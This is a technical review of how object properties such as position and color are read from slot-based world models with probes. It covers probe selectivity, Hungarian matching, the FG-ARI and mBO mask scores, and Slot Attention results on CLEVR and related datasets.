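# Reading the properties of single objects from slot-based world models

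## Slots, probes and the matching of predictions to objects

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often given the actions of an agent such as a robot. Its main use is planning. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the promise of learning an environment's dynamics from recorded trajectories and then using the model to plan toward arbitrary goals. A slot-based world model stores the scene as a set of separate vectors, called slots, each meant to hold one object. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to read an object's position, shape, color and velocity from its slot, in both current and predicted frames.

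A table holds two balls, a red one on the left and a blue one on the right, and a robot finger can push them. The plan is to push the red ball to the right for five steps. A camera image of the table has tens of thousands of pixels. In many world models, an encoder network turns each image into a smaller latent vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training, rather than a designer, determines what these numbers represent, and a single number need not mean anything on its own.

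A model with a distributed representation encodes the whole table in one such vector, with no part reserved for either ball. A slot-based model instead uses a fixed number of vectors, called slots. With three slots, a well-trained model might represent the red ball in slot 1, the blue ball in slot 2 and the table top in slot 3. Binding is the assignment of one object's visual features to one slot. Many systems do this with the Slot Attention algorithm, which makes the slots compete for regions of the image. The region assigned to a slot is called its mask.

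Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, list three requirements from earlier work for object-centric representations: each object has its own vector, all the vectors use the same format, and each vector keeps factors such as position and color separate. They drop the third requirement in their own study because it is hard to meet even in scenes with one object. The red ball's horizontal position may therefore be spread across all the numbers in its slot and mixed with color and size, so another model has to extract it.

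The world model takes the slots at one time step, together with an action, and predicts the slots at the next. Feeding its output back in gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states. *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes et al., 2019) introduced OP3, an early system of this kind. Its central rule is that the same function updates every object. For the red ball, that function combines the ball's own motion, the effect of the finger's push and the summed effects of all the other objects. The red ball's next state must depend on the blue ball's current state for the model to predict a collision. So some information about the blue ball can enter the red ball's slot even when the model works as intended.

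### The claim that slots make plans easier to inspect

*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026), a paper on a slot-based planning model, argues that object-level predictions "make a plan easier to inspect" because they show how the model expects each entity to move under a proposed sequence of actions. A single vector for the whole scene has no obvious part that shows where one object will go. In the ball scene, a person could follow the rollout of the five pushes and see the red ball's predicted position move right while the blue ball's stays the same until, say, step four, when both change. If the readout shows the blue ball passing the edge of the table, that person can reject the plan before the finger moves.

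Reading the red ball's position from a slot-based world model requires several conditions to hold. The ball has to be entirely in one slot, and its position has to be recoverable from that slot in predicted states as well as in encoded images. The ball has to stay in the same slot for the whole rollout, and the person has to know which slot that is.

Donninelli and Panizon cite OP3 for the claim, but the OP3 experiments are only partly relevant to it, because they measured how well the system planned, not how well people could read its plans. Veerapaneni and colleagues argue that binding gives the system a "pointer" to each object. In a block-building task, they compared specifying what to pick up by a point in the image with specifying it by an entity, whose location the system then looks up. With two blocks, accuracy was 55% for image points and 80% for entities. With three blocks, it was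 41% and 55%. A planner can evidently address single objects through their slots, but a person still needs to translate slots into positions, usually with a probe.

### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small model that predicts a known property from the representations of a larger one. The larger model stays frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, so the probe cannot reshape the slots to suit itself. To build a probe for the ball scene, a researcher takes images from a simulator, which has the true position of every ball on file, runs them through the encoder, and collects pairs of slot vector and true position. The simplest probe is linear:

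x̂ = w · s + b

A linear probe predicts an object's horizontal position by multiplying each number in the slot s by a weight, then adding up the products and a constant. An MLP, a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, can also combine the numbers in nonlinear ways. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out images, which were not used to train it. Dittadi and colleagues trained a linear probe and MLPs with up to three hidden layers on 10,000 images and tested them on 2,000. They could apply the same probe to every slot because all slots share a common format.

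For a property with a few possible values, such as color, the score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For a number such as position there are two common scores. R squared compares the probe's squared errors with the errors of always answering with the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

R² is 1 for perfect readouts, 0 for readouts no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Pearson r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures only how close the relationship between readouts and true values is to a straight line. If the red ball is really at 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm in four images and the probe gives 3, 4, 5 and 6, r is 1, while R² is 1 − 16/5 = −2.2. A linear probe will rarely be off by a constant amount like this on images similar to its training images, because training removes a constant offset. It could well be off in this way on predicted slots, whose values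 may drift as a rollout goes on. A high r for a rollout therefore doesn't establish that the readouts match the ball's true positions.

A probe's score means little without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language models, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low and lists the comparisons researchers have used: the most frequent answer, a probe on a network with random weights, and, as an upper reference point, a model trained directly for the property. The random network is harder to beat than one might guess, since even random features preserve much of the input. The most frequent answer can also be hard to beat. If four balls in five are red, a probe that always answers "red" scores 80% on color.

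### What a high score leaves open

A high score on held-out images shows that the probe can recover the property from the slot, but not that the world model uses that information. Belinkov explains that the probe is trained separately from the original model, and that the original task plays no role in the probe's training. In the ball scene, color may be easy to read from slot 1 even though it doesn't affect how balls roll, and the predictor may ignore it.

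Showing that a model uses a property requires intervening on the model's vectors. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's vectors by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out what the probes had found. Removing a property with a high probe score did not always reduce the model's performance much. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model did better on examples designed to test subject–verb agreement. The corresponding test for a slot model would be to shift the blue ball's position inside slot 2 and see whether the predicted collision shifts with it.

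A strong probe can also compute a property that the representation does not make explicit. For example, a large network can learn to find the position of the red ball in the raw image of the table, even though pixels are not an object-centric representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a representation loses no information, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

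Hewitt and Liang used a control task to test how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in a vocabulary a random label, the same one each time the word appeared, so that a probe could get the labels right only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. In tagging parts of speech, an MLP scored 97.3 on the real labels and 92.8 on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP's advantage of 0.1 points on the real task may therefore reflect only its greater ability to memorize. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2 on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

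*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a check on probes. Applying this check to slots takes some thought, because a probe can memorize words that recur, whereas a ball's position varies continuously. Belinkov had already found it unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words.

Pimentel and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, argue against weak probes because the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. The disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. Someone who only needs a correct position for the red ball may not care how much computation the probe did to get it. But the claim about inspection is that slots should be easier to read than one vector for the whole scene. A strong probe makes that comparison less informative,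 because it could separate the two balls by itself. A linear probe can do less of this separation, so its accuracy depends more on the slots having done it already.

Probes of any strength are also limited to properties that somebody picked in advance. If nobody labeled the balls' spin, no probe will reveal that the predicted collision depends on it.

### Which slot is which ball

A probe applied to the slots of one image gives a position and a color for each slot. Training or scoring the probe requires deciding which of these readouts to compare with which ball. The slot numbers cannot be used for this, because the order of the slots is arbitrary. The red ball may be in slot 1 for one image and in slot 2 for the next, and both assignments are correct. In many models the slots start out interchangeable, and something has to make them differ. In OP3, this is random noise in the initial guess.

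The usual solution is to compute a loss for every pair of slot and ball and to look for the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total. Call the red ball A and the blue ball B, and suppose the losses are these:

| | Ball A (red) | Ball B (blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Slot 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Matching slot 1 first, to whichever object gives it the lower loss, works badly here. It pairs slot 1 with A and leaves B for slot 2, for a total loss of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Pairing slot 1 with B and slot 2 with A gives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is almost two thirds lower even though slot 1's own loss is higher.

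With two balls, one can try both assignments. With seven slots and seven objects there are 5,040 assignments, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. Every complete assignment takes exactly one entry from each row and each column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers every total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In the two-ball example, the algorithm first subtracts the smallest entry in each row from that row, which leaves slot 1 with 0 and 0.1 and slot 2 with 0 and 0.8. It then does the same with the columns, which lowers B's column by 0.1, to 0 and 0.7. The entries for slot 1 with B and slot 2 with A are now both zero. Since no entry is negative, no other assignment can have a lower total. The amounts subtracted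 (0.2, 0.1 and 0.1) add up to this assignment's original total, 0.4. Larger tables often need more rounds to produce a complete assignment of zeros.

In loss matching, as Dittadi and colleagues use the term, the table's entries are the probe's own prediction errors. In mask matching, they measure how poorly each slot's mask fits each object's true mask, so the readouts don't affect the assignment. The two methods disagree when a slot's mask covers one object but its readout describes another. Suppose slot 1's mask lies on the red ball and slot 2's on the blue ball, and the prediction errors are those in the table. Mask matching pairs slot 1 with A and slot 2 with B, for a loss of 1.1. Loss matching swaps the pairs, for a loss of 0.4. Someone who used the masks to find the red ball's slot would read the wrong ball's position, and only the higher loss under mask matching would reveal the problem.

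Loss matching can inflate a probe's score in another way. Dittadi and colleagues note that if a probe's constant guesses are varied enough, the algorithm may find a suitable object for most of them. For example, suppose the two balls lie at random points on a line from 0 to 1, and a probe outputs 1/3 and 2/3 for every image. Matching assigns the left ball to 1/3 and the right ball to 2/3. The mean squared error is then 1/18, against a variance of 1/12, so R² is 1/3 even though the probe never used the image. The risk is greatest with distributed representations, where one probe outputs the properties of all objects at once. If a probe handles each slot separately, its constant guess has to be the same for every slot, unless the slots differ in some fixed way.

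When there are more slots than balls, the total includes only one term per ball, so a spare slot that reads out a third, nonexistent ball does not affect the score, though it could confuse someone inspecting a plan.

Both kinds of matching need the objects' true properties or outlines, which are not yet known for a plan that no one has carried out. An experimenter can pair each predicted slot afterwards with the ball it fits, but a person inspecting a plan has to pair them beforehand, using the masks in the present frame, and then assume that each slot continues to represent the same ball.

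### Scoring the masks: FG-ARI and mBO

Researchers mostly use two scores to check from the masks whether each ball has its own slot. In a 16-pixel version of the table image, 4 pixels show the red ball, 4 the blue ball and 8 the table top.

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, counts pairs of pixels. Two pixels of the red ball should share a mask, and a red and a blue pixel should not. Pixels that truly belong to the background do not count. The preprint of Dittadi and colleagues' study, *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021), gives the formula, which corrects for chance. In simpler letters it is:

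FG-ARI = (P − E) / (½(T + M) − E), where E = T × M / N

N is the number of pairs among the 8 ball pixels, which is 28. T counts the pairs in the same ball (6 + 6 = 12), M counts the pairs in the same mask, and P counts the pairs in both the same ball and the same mask. If each ball has its own mask, P, T and M are all 12 and the score is 1. If the red ball splits evenly between two slots, P and M fall to 8, E is about 3.4, and the score is 0.70.

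The mean best overlap (mBO) is the overlap between each true object and the mask that overlaps it best, averaged over objects. Overlap is the number of pixels that the object and mask share, divided by the number that lie in either. Unlike the Hungarian algorithm, mBO does not require a one-to-one assignment, so a single mask can be the best one for both balls.

| Masks | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
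| One tight mask per ball | 1 | 1 |
| One mask per ball, each also covering 4 table pixels | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red ball split evenly between two slots | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One mask over the whole image | 0 | 0.25 |

The row with the table pixels shows a known weakness of FG-ARI. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which uses both scores, notes that FG-ARI does not penalize a mask for extending into the background, while mBO does. *SPOT* (2023), a paper on a slot model for photographs, shows a stranger failure. On the Pascal photographs, assigning every pixel to a single slot earned an FG-ARI of 49.9 out of 100, the highest in its comparison. The same assignment earns 0 in the ball scene. The Pascal score is probably so high because some photographs have only one labeled object, for which the formula gives 0/0 and software by convention returns a perfect score.

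The two scores can also rank models in opposite orders. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) compares its slot model with an older one, DINOSAUR, on Pascal. One version of DINOSAUR scores higher on FG-ARI (24.6 against 17.6) but lower on mBO for individual objects (39.7 against 49.1). The paper also treats mask scores as a proxy for the quality of the representation. This is common but somewhat risky because neither score involves the slot vectors, so a slot with a perfect mask around the red ball can still encode the blue ball's position.

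For video, *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) computes both scores frame by frame and over all frames together. The two results differ greatly when slots swap objects. If slots 1 and 2 swap balls between two frames of the 16-pixel scene, the FG-ARI is 1 for each frame alone but −0.07 for the two frames together, which is slightly worse than chance.

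## Slot Attention on CLEVR: training slots to state object properties

Slot Attention has become the most common algorithm for binding objects to slots. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) and tested it on still images of simple rendered objects. Their system does not predict the future, so it is not a world model, but later slot-based world models build on it. They trained the slots to reconstruct the image in one experiment, and in another to let a small network output each object's position, shape, material, color and size.

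### From image features to slots

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per location, and adds a code for its location to each vector. Without this code, the algorithm would treat the features as an unordered set. *Supplementary Material for Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* reports that when the code was removed, predictions of position became clearly worse, but predictions of color and the other categorical properties did not worsen.

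All slots start as random draws from the same Gaussian distribution, whose mean and variance the model learns. The algorithm then updates them in three rounds. In each round, learned linear maps turn every feature i into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and every slot j into a query qⱼ. The score of a feature against a slot is the dot product of key and query, divided by the square root of their length D (64 numbers here):

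Mᵢⱼ = kᵢ · qⱼ / √D

A softmax turns each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1 over the slots:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

If a feature scores 2 against slot 1 and 0 against slot 2, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so slot 1 gets a share of 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and slot 2 gets 0.12. One slot's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. Ordinary attention normalizes over the features instead, which removes this competition. Locatello and colleagues found that it did much worse in both experiments.

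Each slot then receives a weighted mean of the values:

uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ vᵢ, where Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₗ Aₗⱼ

In the 16-pixel image of the table, 4 pixels are red, 4 are blue and 8 show the table top. Each pixel counts as one feature. Suppose the red pixels score 2 against slot 1 and 0 against slot 2, the blue pixels score the reverse, and the table pixels score the same against both. Slot 1 then draws 44% of its update from the red ball, 6% from the blue ball and 50% from the table. The 6% is leakage between slots, which can become tiny but never exactly zero because the shares come from a softmax.

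Finally, a gated recurrent unit (a small network that combines an old state with new input) merges the update into the slot's previous value, and an MLP refines the result. The new slots supply the queries for the next round. As slot 1 comes to resemble the red ball's features, its scores for them rise. In the reconstruction experiment, the masks still mixed parts of several objects after the first round but picked out single objects by the second.

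### Why one readout network can serve every slot

Slot Attention is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the initial slots reorders the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. This holds because every step applies the same weights to every slot, and the softmax's sum over slots doesn't depend on their order. Any slot can therefore bind any object, and all slots come to use the same format. A readout network that can extract the red ball's position from slot 1 can also extract it from slot 2. The same symmetry lets us add slots after training, since a new slot is another draw from the same distribution.

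A drawback of equivariance is that two identical slots always receive identical updates. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image with two cats and a dog. If two queries both stand for "cat", each returns the average of the two cats' positions. Slots start with different random values, but they can become similar in a later round, and the algorithm then cannot easily separate them.

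### The supervised experiment

CLEVR is a dataset of rendered scenes, each with three to ten objects on a plain floor. Every object has a 3D position and one of three shapes, two materials, eight colors and two sizes. *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (2019) had already used CLEVR for predicting all of these properties from the image. Locatello and colleagues gave their model ten slots and applied the same MLP, with one hidden layer of 64 units, to each. The MLP outputs 19 numbers per slot: three coordinates, 15 scores for the possible categories, and one for presence, which should be 1 if the slot holds an object and 0 if it doesn't. They used Hungarian matching to pair the outputs with the true objects, then trained the whole system, including the slots and the image encoder, to reduce the prediction error on 70,000 images.

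The score is average precision (AP). A prediction is correct if it exactly matches the shape, material, color and size of an object in the image and its predicted position is within a chosen distance of that object's true position. To compute AP, one ranks all predictions by their presence score and, going down the list, tracks precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, if an image has two objects and the three ranked predictions are correct, wrong and correct, precision is 1 when the first object is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so AP is 0.83. If the wrong prediction had ranked last, AP would be 1. Because AP depends on the ranking, an AP of 94% doesn't mean that 94% of the predictions are correct.

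Slot Attention scored 94.3% with no limit on distance. Its score fell to 86.7% at a limit of 1 unit, 56.0% at 0.5, 10.8% at 0.25 and 0.9% at 0.125, on coordinates that run from −3 to 3. A baseline that computed ten ordered slots with an ordinary MLP instead of attention scored 19.8% with no limit and 1.4% at 1 unit.

Even the 0.5 limit is loose. A small sphere in these scenes has a radius of about 0.35, so a predicted position can count as correct and still lie outside the object. If the robot's table were 60 cm wide and covered the same coordinate range, 0.5 units would be 5 cm, which is too coarse to tell whether a ball near the edge is about to fall.

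The supplement also gives individual readouts for a few difficult images. In one with four objects, all categories are right and the positions are off by 0.34, 0.12, 0.47 and 0.07. A worse kind of error appears in a crowded image with ten objects, including two identical small blue metal spheres at floor coordinates (0.33, 2.72) and (−1.50, −0.34). After a fourth round of attention, one more than in training, the readouts place the spheres at (−0.56, 1.16) and (−0.60, 1.13). Both positions are close to the midpoint between the true spheres, (−0.59, 1.19), which has no object within 1.5 units. Both readouts still count as correct when scoring sets no limit on distance. The error looks very much like the two cats, although Locatello and colleagues describe the errors in crowded scenes only as a difficulty in segmenting them.

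The number of slots also matters. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that standard Slot Attention got worse when it had many more slots at test time than in training. The weighted mean may be part of the reason, since it discards how much total attention each slot received, so a spare slot that received little attention still gets a full-sized update. Having too few slots also hurts. In *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024), position readouts from a model with three slots had an R² below 0 on the same scenes.

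### Masks, and where the background goes

The supervised model was trained without object outlines, but its attention masks, which show each slot's share of every feature, reached an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 78.0% against the true outlines. Training the model to predict a set of separate objects was apparently enough to make the slots divide the image roughly along object boundaries.

In the unsupervised experiment, a decoder turned each slot into a picture and a mask, and the pictures were blended according to the masks. The model was trained only to reduce the difference between the blended picture and the original image. With seven slots, it reached an FG-ARI of 98.8% on CLEVR6, the scenes with at most six objects. This score is not directly comparable with the 78.0%, which comes from attention masks, at a lower resolution and on scenes with up to ten objects.

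The high score does not cover the background. Locatello and colleagues observed that the model typically spreads a uniform background over all slots instead of giving it its own slot. In a variant with 11 slots, only one of five training runs produced a separate background slot. The softmax may explain this, since it makes the attention weights of each floor feature sum to 1 across the slots, and nothing in the training signal penalizes an even split. Locatello and colleagues consider the spreading harmless to object separation and reconstruction.

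In *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) trained Slot Attention ten times on CLEVR6 and got an average FG-ARI of 97.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.6. When they also counted background pixels, the average was 63.0% and the standard deviation 42.1, so some runs must have separated the background well and others hardly at all. Smoothing the attention scores with a small learned filter raised this second average to 89.9% and cut its standard deviation to 2.2. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) added "register" slots to absorb surplus attention, which substantially reduced the mixing of objects with background but did not eliminate it.

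Background that spreads into an object's slot is a manageable problem when reading properties. A readout network can learn to ignore the floor in a slot, at least while the floor looks as it did in training. The masks are harder to use, because a mask that covers both the red ball and half the table does not show clearly where the ball is.

### Trained to be read

In the CLEVR experiment, the error signal passed through the readout network into the slots, so training could change them until the labeled properties were easy to extract. A probe on frozen slots, by contrast, can only use what another task has already put into them. *QASA* (2026), for example, trains a shared predictor with Hungarian matching on frozen slots from photographs. The CLEVR result therefore shows that slots can hold these properties in a shared format, but not that slots trained to reconstruct an image or predict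 its future will do so.

What the slots hold also depends on how much weight training gives each property. Locatello and colleagues tried applying the loss after every round and scaling up the coordinates, which makes position errors count for more. According to the figures in *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2021), raising the scale from 2 to 6 made positions more accurate but led to more mistakes about the categories. AP at 0.125 rose from 2.6% to 7.9%, while AP with no distance limit fell from 96.4% to 90.6%.

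### Results at strict distance limits

Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module*, object that Slot Attention does well on CLEVR only at loose thresholds, where the predicted position may be badly wrong. The numbers bear them out, and several later methods did far better:

| AP in %, by distance limit | None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
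|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention (2020) | 94.3 | 86.7 | 56.0 | 10.8 | 0.9 | – |
| Slot Attention, retrained in 2024 | 97.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 | 62.5 | 23.6 | 4.6 |
| SA-MESH | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 47.6 | 12.5 |
| iDSPN | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 76.9 | 32.3 |
| Slot Mixture Module | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 92.1 | 47.3 |

The second row suggests that much of the original weakness came from training. Kirilenko and colleagues kept the algorithm but used more rounds, rescaled the coordinates and stopped the error signal before the last round. AP at 0.125 rose from 0.9% to 23.6%.

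SA-MESH, by Zhang and colleagues, adjusts the scores so that each feature goes almost entirely to one slot. It also adds a tiny amount of noise, which it amplifies when two slots are nearly alike. Together, these changes address the 6% of the blue ball in slot 1 and the problem of the two cats.

In Slot Attention, a slot is built around the mean of its features, so two groups of features with the same mean but different spreads look the same. Kirilenko and colleagues' Slot Mixture Module adds the variance around the mean, then compresses the result to the original slot size. With the same training conditions and number of trainable parameters as the retrained Slot Attention, it raised AP at 0.125 from 23.6% to 92.1%, so slots are not inherently limited to coarse positions.

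The iDSPN row counts against the claim that slots make properties easier to read. This model, from the 2021 paper on multiset-equivariant prediction, compresses the whole image into a single vector and turns that vector into a set of objects by numerical optimization. It has no slots that attend to parts of the image, yet it located objects far more precisely than any version of Slot Attention available at the time. The comparison is confounded because iDSPN used a much deeper image encoder. Its decoder also does a lot of computation, much like the strong probes that Hewitt and Liang warned about. Still, a system can evidently output accurate properties of single objects without keeping each object in its own slot. Slots could add a way to see which part of the representation, and which part of the image, a readout came from.

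### Do the attention masks explain the readouts?

Locatello and colleagues suggest that the masks can be "valuable for debugging and interpreting the predictions of the model". They add that more work is needed to establish how well attention explains a network's overall predictions.

There is good reason to inspect the masks when debugging. Zhang and colleagues found that some Slot Attention runs reconstructed images well even though their masks cut the image into fixed regions regardless of its content. This failure was easy to see in the masks but would not have shown up in the training loss.

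The masks are weaker as explanations of a particular readout. They show which features went into a slot in one round, but each feature already combines information from many pixels. In the CLEVR property network, a feature can draw on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels in an image of 128 × 128, so a feature at the edge of the red ball may also carry information about a blue ball beside it. A mask can also cover much less of an object than the slot represents. In SA-MESH, attention covers only a small spot inside each object, yet the decoder reconstructs the whole object from the slot. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) describes the same pattern, with attention on small regions and decoder masks that approximate full outlines. Finally, the last mask doesn't show what a slot took in during earlier rounds, when the masks still mixed several objects, and the recurrent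 update can preserve that information.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that attention maps alone do not provide causal explanations. To test whether the readout for the red ball depends only on what is inside its slot's mask, one could change something outside the mask, such as the color of the blue ball, and check whether the readout changes.

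## Probing frozen slots in synthetic scenes and natural images

A slot model can also learn without labels, by reconstructing images, and a probe can then test whether its frozen slots encode object properties. For *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi and colleagues trained 250 models this way and probed the 200 trained on scenes with labeled properties. The study took about 1.44 years of processor time. The probes often failed on objects unlike any in the training images.

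### The models and the scenes

The study covers four slot models. MONet uses a recurrent network to mask out one object at a time and encodes each masked region as a slot. GENESIS works similarly but also learns which arrangements of masks are likely, so it can generate new scenes. Slot Attention fills all its slots in parallel. SPACE lays a grid over the image, looks for an object near each cell, and uses a few extra slots for the background.

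For comparison, Dittadi and colleagues trained two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which have distributed representations. A VAE compresses the whole image into one vector and reconstructs the image from it. One has an ordinary decoder, while the other's decoder first copies the vector to every image location and adds that location's coordinates.

| Dataset | Scene | Objects | Slots | Labeled properties |
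|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR6 | Solids on a plain floor | 3–6 | 7 | Position, color, material, shape, size |
| Multi-dSprites | Flat shapes that may overlap | 2–5 | 6 | Position, color, shape, scale |
| Tetrominoes | Tetris-like pieces on black | 3 | 4 | Position, color, shape |
| Shapestacks | Towers of solids | 2–6 | 7 | Color, shape |
| Objects Room | Solids in a room | 1–3 | 7 | None |

SPACE used more slots, 21 on Tetrominoes and 69 on the other datasets. Ten training runs per slot model per dataset produced 200 models, and five per VAE per dataset produced another 50. Objects Room has masks but no property labels, so the probes ran on the other four datasets.

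Dittadi and colleagues trained the probes on 10,000 images, tested them on 2,000, and used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training. Each probe predicts all of an object's properties at once. The main results use loss matching and an MLP probe with one hidden layer.

### Property by property

Probes could read most properties accurately from most of the slot models. For Slot Attention, the appendix shows that probe strength mattered for some properties but not others. A linear probe on Slot Attention identified the shape of every tetromino, out of 19 possibilities, while the other three slot models needed larger probes to do well. On CLEVR6, however, a probe with one hidden layer read both color and shape from Slot Attention clearly better than a linear probe did. It is a little surprising that the slots don't encode color more directly, since color seems like the simplest property to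 encode.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Image Augmentation for Object Manipulation*, give figures for each property on CLEVR6. They froze two models and trained a three-layer MLP for each property. The first model is Slot Attention with the learned smoothing filter from their earlier work. The second, SlotAug, also sees a shifted, rescaled or recolored copy of each training image, together with numbers that describe the change, and learns to adjust its slots so that the decoder draws the changed copy. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for perfect readouts:

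| Property | Smoothed Slot Attention | SlotAug |
|---|---|---|
| Size (2 values) | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| Material (2 values) | 70.4 | 82.6 |
| Shape (3 values) | 59.1 | 73.0 |
| Color (8 values) | 63.5 | 78.2 |
| Position, within 0.15 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Position, within 0.05 | 51.8 | 77.2 |

Relative to random guessing, the probe read color much better than size, even though color has a lower score in the first column. A random guess is right about half the time for size and an eighth of the time for color. The probe read size and material rather poorly for properties with only two values.

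### Reading single objects from one vector

A VAE has no separate slot for each object, so its probe has to take the whole vector and output the properties of all objects together. Dittadi and colleagues made the vector as long as all the slots combined. They split the probe's output into as many pieces as there would have been slots and matched the pieces with the true objects.

Even with representations of equal length, the VAE probe has much more to learn than the slot probe. On CLEVR6, an object's properties take up 17 numbers: two coordinates and 15 scores for the possible categories. With 64 numbers per slot, a linear slot probe has 64 × 17 = 1,088 weights, leaving out the constants. It applies the same weights to every slot, so each image provides several examples to learn from. The linear VAE probe has 448 inputs and 119 outputs, which makes 53,312 weights, 49 times as many. It also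 has to learn how to report a color or a position separately for each set of 17 outputs. Some of the gap in scores may come from this extra learning on the same 10,000 images. That would still be a practical advantage of slots, but it wouldn't show that they hold more information.

Matching causes a second difficulty, because loss matching can reward a VAE probe for varied guesses that don't depend on the image. Dittadi and colleagues also tried sorting the true objects in a fixed order, such as by each property in turn, so that each part of the output has a definite target. But a constant guess can score well here too. If objects are sorted from left to right, guessing "far left" for the first one will often be nearly correct. They therefore computed a separate baseline for each case, the best score a probe can get without using its input, but still described the two kinds of representation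 as difficult to compare.

The VAEs generally scored lower than the slot models, though sometimes only slightly. Probes on the VAEs predicted color and size on CLEVR6 and color on Tetrominoes relatively well, and much better than the baseline. Several other good VAE scores, including those for position on all three datasets that label it, are less impressive because their baselines were also high.

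Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the information is present in the VAE vectors but less accessible. The best support comes from shape on Tetrominoes and color on Shapestacks, where a linear probe did no better than the baseline but probes with one or two hidden layers reached fairly high accuracy. The vectors must therefore have contained the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. For many other properties, larger probes didn't help, and we can't tell from the scores whether the information was missing from the vectors or merely too hard to extract from 10,000 examples. Dittadi and colleagues also leave open how well distributed representations would do with larger models and more data.

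### Do better masks mean better readouts?

If good masks predict good readouts, someone who has masks but no property labels can use the masks to compare models. Dittadi and colleagues ranked their slot models by FG-ARI and by probe score, and the two rankings correlated strongly for every property on every dataset. Probe score also correlated significantly with reconstruction error, but generally less strongly. Scores based on the overlap between masks and objects, similar to mBO, gave inconsistent results. One reason is that Slot Attention often spreads the background over many slots, which reduces overlap but, Dittadi and colleagues argue, should have little effect on the readouts.

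Separating objects and reconstructing them become more distinct tasks when the objects have complex textures. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, covered the objects in Multi-dSprites and CLEVR with painted patterns and compared MONet with Slot Attention. MONet grouped pixels by color, so one slot could hold fragments of several distant objects. With standard settings, it reconstructed the images much more accurately than Slot Attention, which blurred them, but it separated the objects much worse. Probes also consistently read properties less accurately from MONet's slots. Across all the models in the study, probe scores rose with ARI and were only weakly related to reconstruction error. Papa and colleagues note that they probed only properties unrelated to texture, so a model could lose the texture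 without lowering its probe scores.

Similar masks do not guarantee similar readouts. Smoothed Slot Attention and the full version of SlotAug have almost the same ARI on CLEVR6, 95.4% and 95.2%, yet SlotAug's F1 scores are 12 to 25 points higher. FG-ARI is probably best used to rule out models that fail to separate objects, and one still has to probe the slots of the models that remain.

### One unfamiliar object

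Every test so far used objects of the same kinds as in training. Dittadi and colleagues also altered a single object in each test scene, without retraining the slot models. They shifted its color at random, or repainted it in the style of Hokusai's woodblock print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. In Multi-dSprites, where the slot models had seen only ellipses, squares and hearts, they added a triangle.

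A new color or shape usually had little effect on mask quality, as measured by FG-ARI, except for Slot Attention on Tetrominoes. The new texture caused a moderate drop in some cases. Readouts of the unchanged objects stayed about as accurate as before. This is good evidence that slots can keep a strange object on the table from making the readouts for the red and blue balls less accurate.

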